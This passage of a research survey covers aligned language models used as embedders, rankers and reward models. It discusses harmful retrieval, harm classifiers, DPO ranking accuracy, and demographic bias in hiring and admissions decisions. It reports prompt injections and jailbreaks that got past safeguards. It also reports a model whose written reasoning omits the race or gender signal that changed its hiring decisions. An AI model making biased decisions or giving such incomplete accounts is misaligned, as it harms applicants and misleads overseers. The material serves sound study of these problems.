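The first part makes the new vector match the teacher's vector for the answer. The second trains the ten vectors to hold enough information for the chat model to reconstruct the answer token by token. Training changes only the new tokens and the extra layers, so the chat model's own weights stay the same. After training, the embedder needs one pass over a query and doesn't write an answer.

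BehnamGhader and colleagues used Qwen3 models of several sizes to compare this method with the LLM2Vec embedders that served as teachers. The harmful scores are the percentage of AdvBench-IR queries whose matching passage ranked in the top five. The ordinary scores, which serve as a control, are averages over ten standard retrieval tests.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful, LLM2Vec | Harmful, LLM2Vec-Gen | Ordinary, LLM2Vec | Ordinary, LLM2Vec-Gen |
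|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| 8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 43.3 |

Ordinary retrieval serves as a control because an embedder that is bad at searching in general also finds few harmful passages. Harmful retrieval fell by 8 to 11 points, while ordinary retrieval rose slightly at two sizes and fell by 1.3 points at the third, so a general decline in retrieval can't explain the drop. Harmless how-to articles in the same format as the harmful ones would be a closer control, since the ordinary tests use different kinds of text.

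Two further results suggest that refusals make the embedder safer. When BehnamGhader and colleagues decoded the vectors for harmful queries back into text, they got refusals. They also trained versions of the 4B embedder on answers from other models. The versions trained on answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, generally retrieved more harmful passages, and did worse than the LLM2Vec embedders. Every version was built on the same 4B model, so its aligned weights alone didn't make the embedder safer. The difference came from the written answers, which are what RLHF trains.

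The improvement is still limited. Harmful retrieval rises with model size under both methods, and the 8B LLM2Vec-Gen embedder finds almost as many harmful passages as the 1.7B LLM2Vec one. Larger models are better at searching, and their refusals don't offset this.

One likely reason is that a good refusal mentions the subject of the request, such as fraud, so its vector stays fairly close to passages on that subject. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that refusals had not all collapsed into one generic vector. The average cosine similarity between harmful queries' embeddings was 0.67, compared with 0.61 when they instructed the same embedder to repeat the query. They count the remaining differences as a strength because a system can still tell one harmful request from another, but those differences also preserve the information that a search needs.

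Anyone choosing an embedder for search quality would probably not pick LLM2Vec-Gen. A conventional LLM2Vec embedder made from the same 8B model and trained on labelled pairs scores 55.2 on the ordinary retrieval tests, 12 points higher.

The scores in this table aren't comparable with those in the earlier study. LLM2Vec has a top-five score of 81.92% there and 54.2% here, but the first is a Llama model trained on labelled pairs and the second is a Qwen model trained without them. The instructions also differ, as do the descriptions of the collection. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy count 1,796 harmful passages and add Wikipedia to them, while *LLM2VEC-GEN* gives 1,796 as the total for both. The change from 81.92% to 45.0% therefore isn't evidence of progress.

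### Classifiers that read hidden states

Hidden states are more useful for safety when someone trains a classifier on them. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and found that a flat boundary in the hidden space can separate texts with different meanings. They trained a small neural network on final-layer hidden states to detect harmful prompts. Adding this detector substantially raised refusal rates for malicious queries and prompt injections (instructions hidden in other text) that had got past both the model's own alignment and an external text filter.

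This doesn't conflict with the poor results in search. A classifier can learn to rely on the few directions that indicate harm, but cosine similarity uses every direction and has no rule for what harm should mean. In fact, information about harm can make search results worse. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for the topic and one for harmfulness:

| Text | Topic | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
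| Query asking how to make a bomb | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage with instructions | 1 | 0.5 |
| News report about a bomb disposal team | 1 | −0.5 |

A classifier can separate the harmful texts from the harmless one by the sign of the second number. But that number also makes the query more similar to the instructions (cosine similarity 1) than to the news report (0.6). Without it, the two passages would tie. An embedder that represents harm accurately may therefore match harmful queries with harmful passages more reliably.

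A search company could use the same information differently by running a classifier on each query's vector and stopping the search if it classifies the query as harmful. The system has to compute that vector anyway, so the check adds very little computation. The classifier would need training and testing on the finished embedder, because Saglam and colleagues worked with language models that hadn't gone through contrastive training. Reusing an old classifier is risky even between related models. Chan and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on a base model still worked after reinforcement learning but did worse after supervised fine-tuning.

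It is also unclear how much alignment contributes to this success. Saglam and colleagues found that prompts eliciting careful reasoning or aligned behaviour made the separation clearer, but this is an effect of prompting, and a base model may represent harmfulness just as clearly. If so, the classifier would be a new safeguard built on what the model learned in pretraining, not something retained from RLHF.

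### Whether a search model should refuse

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy argue that researchers should develop retrievers that can't carry out malicious requests but still work well for ordinary ones. The main argument for this is that an embedder's developers don't control which documents others search with it. Someone who indexes the open web can't inspect every page, and a safe embedder would protect all such systems. A query can also reveal an intention that no single document does. For example, a chemistry article may be harmless in a library but dangerous as the answer to a request for a poison.

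The alternative is to leave the embedder alone and remove harmful documents from the collection. This works with any retriever, and an operator has to classify each document only once, using its full text instead of a short query. It also preserves other uses of embeddings. Moderators use them to find copies of abusive posts, and a model that moved such posts away from queries describing them would make that work harder. Nurses searching for overdose symptoms also need accurate results.

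Filters need to catch nearly every harmful passage. AdvBench-IR has about 3.5 harmful passages per query. If a filter missed 5% of them, independently of one another, at least one would remain for about 16% of queries, and the newer retrievers are good at finding whatever is left. Filtering also can't handle information that is harmful only when certain people have it, such as a home address. An embedder would struggle with this too, since a stalker and a courier may type the same query.

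A more basic weakness of a refusing embedder is that a determined person who has a harmful collection can search it with a different model. Contriever already ranks the matching passage first in half of cases. A refusing embedder would protect only systems whose operators choose it, and those operators can usually filter their documents or check queries with a classifier. For a company's internal document search, filtering is better because the company controls the collection and can correct mistakes without retraining the model. A web search engine has a stronger reason to check queries, but it can use a separate classifier and update it whenever people find a way around it.

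## Ranking texts by likelihood or by reward

A ranking program can take a score for each text directly from a language model instead of comparing embeddings. The several ways to do this can put the same texts in different orders.

### Four ways to rank

Suppose a program has to sort three answers to a customer's question, best first.

| Method | What the program reads | What RLHF trains |
|---|---|---|
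| Likelihood | The probability that the model gives to each answer | Probabilities of answers, but not the order of any given pair |
| Probability of "yes" | The next-token probability after a question such as "Is this a good answer?" | Only what the model would write in reply |
| Ordered list | A ranking that the model writes out | Written text, though perhaps few ranking tasks |
| Reward head | A number computed from the hidden state at the end of each answer | The head itself, but in a separate model |

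Only the ordered list uses the readout that RLHF trains in a chat model. The reward head is a row of weights that multiplies a hidden state to give a single number. Developers fit it to raters' comparisons in the second step of RLHF, so it is the only one of the four trained specifically to rank. But it belongs to the reward model, so someone who downloads only the chat model doesn't get it.

Using the trained readout doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B to rank three small models' answers by harmfulness. Pairs of students had ranked the same answers to 984 prompts. The large models agreed with each other (0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings) more than they agreed with the students (0.53 to 0.60). The large models also judged fewer answers harmful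 than the students did.

These scores look worse than they are because people disagree about harm too. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, Sonnet agreed with the students about as well as the experts did (0.67 versus 0.66), but it agreed less well with the experts (0.57). All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, gave the first clear statement of the problem with likelihoods. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which a language model gives the higher likelihood to the answer that people or a stronger model preferred. Most of the aligned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

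Length explains part of this, because every extra token lowers a text's likelihood, while raters tend to prefer longer answers. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer's log-likelihood is about −14. A 200-token answer has a log-likelihood of about −102, even if each token has a probability of 0.6. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted accuracy, which uses the average log-probability per token.

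The table compares four models before and after alignment training, on a dataset of crowdworkers' choices (HH-RLHF) and one with several raters per pair (Alpaca Farm).

| Model, before → after | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF, adjusted | Alpaca Farm | Alpaca Farm, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 46.3 → 46.2 | 52.1 → 52.0 | 42.1 → 40.2 | 53.0 → 53.4 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 46.5 → 46.7 | 51.9 → 52.5 | 40.4 → 39.1 | 53.6 → 55.6 |
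| Tulu 2 7B → DPO | 46.7 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 |
| Zephyr 7B SFT → DPO | 46.2 → 46.5 | 49.5 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 54.5 → 54.3 |

The adjustment raises accuracy to about chance or slightly above, but alignment changes it by no more than two percentage points. On one dataset of synthetic answers, several aligned models reached adjusted accuracies above 90%, but so did their base models. Gemma was an odd exception there, falling from 93.1% to 56.6% after instruction tuning.

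### How well perfect training would rank

A low score might not be the training method's fault, because the KL penalty keeps the model near a reference that may rank badly. Chen and colleagues calculated how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the raters' formula implies a reward difference of $\log\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

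$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is above one. Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1. Perfect training would reverse their order if more than about 61% of raters preferred the first answer with $\lambda = 0.1$, or more than 99% with $\lambda = 1$.

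On Alpaca Farm, the four aligned models in the table had raw accuracies of 39% to 42%. Their median idealised accuracies over five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 were 93% to 99%.

The idealised figure assumes perfect training on the test pairs, using the true share of raters who prefer each answer. The real models learned from other data, so some of the gap comes from having to generalise to new pairs rather than from a failure of optimisation. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their own training runs by measuring accuracy on the training data.

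### A pair that DPO leaves in the wrong order

In one study, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B were trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run described in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when held-out loss was lowest. Longer training corrected more pairs, but by then the model was overfitting.

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\lambda G)$, where $G$ is how much the preferred answer's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began.

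For the pair with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, the preferred answer starts out 100 times less likely than the other, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.605. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training goes as follows.

| Gain $G$ | Loss | Preferred answer's probability divided by rejected answer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.55 |
| 4.605 | 0.489 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.437 | 4.03 |

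At a gain of 4, the loss has fallen by about a quarter, but a program that ranks by likelihood still puts the rejected answer first.

A pair that the reference had ranked correctly would have the same losses at the same gains, so DPO pushes no harder on a pair in the wrong order than on one in the right order. The loss also doesn't change in any distinctive way at the point where the order reverses.

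Some pairs in real data start much further apart. In one HH-RLHF conversation about choosing a VPN service, raters preferred a long paragraph of advice to the reply "You're welcome." For Pythia, the log-ratio in favour of the short reply was 457.6. Reversing that order at $\lambda = 0.1$ would require a loss of about $10^{-20}$. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, so length also accounts for much of this difficulty.

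### Why the written answers can still improve

Suppose the model reached a gain of 4 by raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0074 and cutting the rejected answer's from 0.1 to 0.0135. It would then write the rejected answer about once in 74 replies instead of once in ten. People reading its replies would see an improvement, but the ranking program would still put the rejected answer first.

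These two answers make up only 2% of the model's replies, however, so the overall quality depends mostly on the other 98%. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows how DPO can go wrong here, using a case with three possible answers in which people slightly prefer *a* to *b* and strongly prefer both to *c*. The starting model writes only *a* and *b*, so the training pairs never include *c*. Suppose DPO reduces the probability of *a* from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of *b* from 0.4 to 0.004, and the rest goes to *c*. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, although the model now gives the worst answer 94% of the time. RLHF with fresh samples would correct this because the model would write *c* during training and get a low reward for it.

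Developers usually measure the quality of a model's answers by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. Chen and colleagues tracked the win rate during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. At first, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They saw a similar pattern when they varied how strongly the loss depended on the reference model.

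A rising win rate is therefore some evidence of better ranking only while the model remains close to its reference. Even then, it suggests only that ranking accuracy is improving, and accuracy can still be near chance.

### What later work adds

No one appears to have published a repeat of Chen and colleagues' survey using models from 2025 or 2026, so its percentages describe an older generation of models. The calculation about the DPO loss applies to any model. Later papers mostly take the survey's result as given. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists difficulty in correcting wrong rankings as a known limitation of DPO, and *FocalPO* (2025) responds by concentrating training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

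*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a small simulation to show a different cause of wrong rankings. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the answers probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, ranking the best answer first but the other two in the wrong order. With 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and five of each other pair, the probabilities were 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best answer ranked last. Real language models have billions of parameters but also share them across answers, so the mix of training pairs could affect their rankings too.

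### A reward head or a probability

DPO trains a score that a program could use for ranking, which is the difference between an answer's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this implicit reward with a reward head. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models, data and loss, so the two differed only in how the reward was computed from the model.

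In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in four others. The reward head and the implicit reward both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the reward head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

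Razin and colleagues explain this by calculating what one training step does to the score of a new answer. If the hidden states stay fixed, a reward head's score changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_w - h_l)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for the preferred and rejected answers. A paraphrase of the preferred answer usually has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. The implicit reward depends on particular tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability away from alternatives such as "Absolutely", even though they mean the same thing.

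The agreement test is extreme because it has so few wordings. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on a large chat dataset. Reward heads were again more accurate than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated test answers, but implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code. The main conclusions for reward heads also held when the researchers trained a model to judge an answer and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. That result doesn't cover an ordinary chat model without such training.

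In another experiment, they trained Pythia-1B to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the model couldn't write a single correct route.

### Biases that reward models inherit

A reward head takes a language model's hidden states as input, so it can also pick up that model's existing tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such tendencies in ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Unlike sampling, this is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

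The Llama-based and Gemma-based models ranked words from a psychological word list differently. Some of these words concern "agency", meaning individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and others concern "communion", meaning relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Over 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts about the worst thing ever.

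On average, the top ten answers from both Gemma-based and Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Their top ten included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

The same split appears in the next-token probabilities of the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. The reward models might still have differed because their developers used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

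The gap shrank with more data, becoming small at around 100,000 pairs in runs on a second dataset that used between 13,000 and 106,000. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another team also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias.

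Li and colleagues' theory of generalisation suggests a reason. If raters rarely have to choose between an answer that praises freedom and one that praises love, their choices provide little information about how to weigh the two, so the starting model's tendencies remain. Collecting more comparisons might not help much if they rarely involve that choice.

Reward models can still be useful for ranking despite these biases. Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a safety failure, and a model's general leanings would matter most in one-word answers to broad questions. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but they didn't measure how often the bias changes the order of two ordinary replies, which someone ranking personal statements or essays would need to know.

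### Training a ranker for safety

A ranker trained on the hidden states can produce a useful ranking. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and takes hidden states from roughly the lowest quarter of its layers. A network with fewer than five million parameters processes the prompt's state together with those of the candidate answers, then scores each answer by its cosine similarity to the prompt. Training raises the scores of answers labelled safe and lowers those of answers labelled harmful.

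Du and colleagues tested this with versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. When the ranker had to choose between a safe and a harmful answer to a new prompt, its average accuracy was 88% to 90% on three safety benchmarks. Rankers trained on one benchmark and tested on another averaged 77% to 86%.

The test was fairly easy, though. Du and colleagues checked the safe answers for words such as "Sorry" and "unable" and the harmful ones for "sure" and "certainly". Searching for these words could probably have separated most of the answers without a language model. The comparison method, a reward model based on GPT-2, was also weak, with averages between 45% and 62%.

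A second experiment is more informative because the ranker chose among answers that the models actually gave to harmful requests. It compares the trained ranker with selection by likelihood, which picks the answer to which the language model itself assigned the highest probability. The table shows how often each method picked a safe answer, averaged over Qwen and Mistral.

| Benchmark | Highest likelihood | Trained ranker |
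|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| SorryBench | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.6% | 39.0% |

The ranker did better on all three, but by 5 to 14 percentage points, and on JailbreakBench it still usually picked a harmful answer. (No ranker can pick a safe answer if all the candidates are harmful.)

The extra training defines the order of the answers, which likelihood does not. The labels specify which answers should come first, and training adjusts the same scores that the program later sorts by. A language model's likelihood combines how safe an answer is with its length, its wording and how common such text is, and RLHF does not separate these factors for a pair of texts that someone else supplies.

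The ranker's success doesn't show that RLHF put the safety information into the hidden states, because the ranker was 88% to 95% accurate with Vicuna, which was trained without RLHF. Vicuna's developers used supervised fine-tuning on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations may have included refusals, so the result doesn't establish that a base model's hidden states contain the same information.

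A ranker that detects harmful instructions may not detect unfair treatment. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Du and colleagues' method chose the less biased of two answers only 52.5% of the time.

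## Ranking people for jobs and places

When a program ranks people, the main danger is unfair treatment, which tests with dangerous requests don't measure. Researchers usually look for it with sets of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of race, gender or disability. In most of these audits the model writes its decision, such as "yes" or "no". RLHF trains this kind of written output, so only the inputs are new.

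### Measuring discrimination in a forced choice

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 aligned models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the education, experience and skills the job requires. Each CV had eight versions that explicitly stated whether the candidate was male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, and had to answer "1" or "2" each time.

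Wang and colleagues then fitted this formula to the choices:

$$\text{odds of choosing A over B} = \exp\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,(a_k - b_k) + \sum_m \gamma_m\,(u_m - v_m) + c\,s\Big)$$

For each demographic label $k$ (female, Black or disabled), $a_k$ is 1 if the label applies to candidate A and 0 if not, and $b_k$ is the same for candidate B. The two candidates' qualifications are $u_m$ and $v_m$, with weights $\gamma_m$. The term $c\,s$ adjusts for which CV came first. The weight $\beta_k$ is the log discrimination ratio. If a woman and a man differ only in gender, the odds of choosing the woman are $e^{\beta}$ to 1.

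For the aligned models together, $\beta$ for women was +0.119. Since $e^{0.119}$ is about 1.13, they chose the woman 13% more often than the man, or about 530 times in 1,000. The coefficient was +0.079 for Black candidates (8% more often) and −0.066 for disabled candidates (6% less often). A year of education had a weight of 0.122, so being a woman counted for about as much as an extra year of education, being Black for about eight extra months, and having a disability for the loss of about six months.

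Every aligned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The models disagreed about disability, although the average was a penalty.

### Whether alignment amplifies bias

Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their base versions to measure what alignment changed. In this table, the aligned weight is the base weight plus the estimated change.

| | Base | Aligned | Increase in size |
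|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| Education, per year | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| Work experience, per year | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Grades, per standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |
| General skills, per standard deviation | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment amplifies the role of demographic identity. It did so in absolute terms, but qualifications and demographic labels together explained almost none of the base models' choices. The base models' low sensitivity to identity wouldn't make them useful for hiring, because they were barely sensitive to qualifications either.

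The weights in such a formula are measured relative to the randomness in the choices, so if alignment had only made the models more consistent, every weight would have grown by the same factor. The five qualification weights grew about fourfold on average. If the weights for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates had grown by that factor, they would have been +0.100, +0.074 and −0.136, respectively.

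The advantages for women and Black candidates are somewhat larger than consistency alone would predict, but the base estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be chance. The disability penalty is smaller than predicted, by nearly three standard errors on a rough calculation. It fell from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education to 0.9.

When two candidates are equally qualified, only the absolute weight the model gives to disability matters, and alignment lowered a disabled candidate's odds from 3% below even to 8% below. When their qualifications differ, an aligned model is much more likely to choose the better-qualified one, and a disability offsets less of a candidate's lead in qualifications.

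The averages also hide differences between CVs and between occupations. When a CV listed no work experience, the aligned models' disability penalty grew from −0.07 to −0.12, and the advantage for women fell from +0.14 to +0.10. The disability penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people.

The test format may cause some of the base models' randomness. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so they may have associations that don't show up when they have to answer "1" or "2". Wang and colleagues left out one base model because it needed too many attempts to give valid answers. "Alignment" in this study covers everything developers did after pretraining, so the results can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning or training in reasoning.

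A forced choice also prevents a model from calling two candidates equal. To test whether forcing a choice creates preferences, *Beyond the Name* (2026) compares instructions that forbid ties with instructions that encourage them.

### Hidden states and training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty inside the models. They started with pairs of CVs from White, male, non-disabled candidates and changed one label on the first CV. They measured how far the change moved the last token's hidden state towards the answer "1" and away from "2", using the difference between the two tokens' output vectors as the direction.

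At the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, the aligned model's movement was higher than the base model's by 0.267 for gender and 0.440 for race, but lower by 0.083 for disability. These differences partly repeat the behavioural result, because the last layer's position along that direction largely determines whether the model answers "1" or "2". Earlier layers provide more independent evidence, but they don't show a consistent move against disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift was positive for all three groups and smallest for disability (+0.049).

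Olmo-3 is the only model family in the study with fully open training data, so Wang and colleagues could also examine that data. Of 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. Examples arguing for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

The ordering fits the models' decisions, but it compares only three groups in one model family. The base models already penalised disability, so greater consistency alone would have enlarged the penalty. Retraining the same model with more examples about disability would test whether the data matter.

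### Prompts and a race subspace

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small aligned models to make university admissions and hiring decisions. Each profile gave a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race. In one set of admissions decisions, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of White, 58% of Asian, 52% of Latino and 50% of Black applicants. Llama 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino applicants in hiring. These gaps aren't typical of the models, because Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced racial differences so they could study the cause.

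Their bias score is the standard deviation of a model's decisions across four racial versions of the same profile, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two versions and rejects the other two.

Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Other instructions reduced the score to zero, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant. Llama often responded to such instructions by accepting nearly everyone.

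Nguyen and Tan then searched for a race subspace, a set of directions in the hidden states that carries the effect of a name. They trained it so that copying this part of the hidden state from one application to another would change the decision the way swapping the names would. This worked up to 85% of the time for Gemma's admissions decisions. The subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained more than race.

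Replacing this part of each applicant's state with an average over all races cut Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. It also reversed the order in admissions, where Gemma accepted 63% of Black applicants and 58% of White applicants.

The edit transferred poorly. Using the admissions subspace for the edit reduced bias in hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. For Llama, editing reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

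### Company details and selective instructions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias prompts could work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one. With short instructions and a CV, the prompts kept racial gaps in interview rates small. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also had an advantage, though it was generally smaller.

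The company text came from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity, but removing that praise left gaps of similar size. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

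They then edited the hidden states of four open-weight models. For each attribute they took the difference between two groups' average states, rescaled it and turned it into a direction $u$ of length 1. The edit moves every state $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

For example, if men average 3 along the direction and women average 1, the edit sets every state to 2 along that direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every token and layer.

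It kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test. It also worked when the only racial signal was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

The transfer was better than Nguyen and Tan found, but the models were also larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of two or three billion. The two studies don't show whether the method or the model size caused the improvement. Either kind of edit requires access to the hidden states, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

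### Searching CVs with embeddings

Recruiters can also use embeddings to find the CVs closest to a job advertisement. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes transformer encoders as the semantic core of many candidate-matching systems.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) audited language models used to search CVs by changing the names on the CVs. According to the Avarna Group's summary, the audit used over 500 CVs and found that the models favoured names associated with White people and men. In a 2025 summary for Brookings, Wilson and Caliskan report that some systems discriminated especially against Black men.

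This is sometimes the opposite of what audits of chat models find, but it isn't evidence that alignment was lost in conversion. The three embedding models came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, as Stephen Downes points out in his note on the paper. That is a base model, so it had no alignment training to carry over.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral with 154 job advertisements. The researchers took the top $n$ CVs, changed the name on each to suggest another race or gender, and counted how many dropped out of the top $n$. On average, about 46% fell out of the top five. When the cutoff was the top 100, every model still excluded more than 12%.

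Much of this is general instability in the rankings. Changing a name to another from the same demographic group had a similar effect, and replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top CVs out of Mistral's top five. A CV near the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change in its vector, so a high exclusion rate doesn't by itself show that a model favours any group.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of CVs from the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%. White men were the most common group in its results for 73% of advertisements. With Cohere's model, White women were the most common group for 48% and Black men for 4%. Seshadri and colleagues can't explain the difference because the companies don't publish enough about how they trained these models.

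*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), a later audit, shows how an embedding's geometry can produce a misleading result. It measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, and treated lower similarity as more bias. Training the multilingual model E5 to imitate a teacher model's outputs lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.60. Training it to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant had no significant effect.

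For vectors of length 1, this score equals the dot product of the men's and women's average vectors. If both groups have the same average $\mu$, the score is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. A model that spreads all biographies further apart, regardless of gender, has a shorter average vector and so a lower score. Yadav found that the result was unstable and sometimes reversed after centring the vectors on their overall average. A second test with stereotyped sentences partly supported an increase in bias, but neither test involves ranking job applicants.

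Removing names may not prevent these effects. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) warns that embeddings can capture gender from word choice and writing style. It tests nine models on biographies with explicit indicators of gender removed.

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, used search results as the training signal. A language model rewrites a job advertisement, an embedding system finds the ten closest candidates, and a score compares their gender and location with a target. The method adjusts the language model's probabilities by a factor of $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ estimates that score. This has the same form as the best RLHF policy, but the feedback comes from who appears in the results instead of from raters. The method changes the advertisement but not the embedding model.

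### Why studies find different directions

| Study | Model's output | Sign of race or gender | Favoured groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choice of two | Stated labels | Women, Black candidates |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no | Mainly names | Women, Black candidates |
| Nguyen and Tan | Yes or no | Names | White and Asian (Gemma); Asian and Latino (Llama) |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding | Names | Men, White candidates |
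| Seshadri and colleagues | Embedding | Names | Varies by model |

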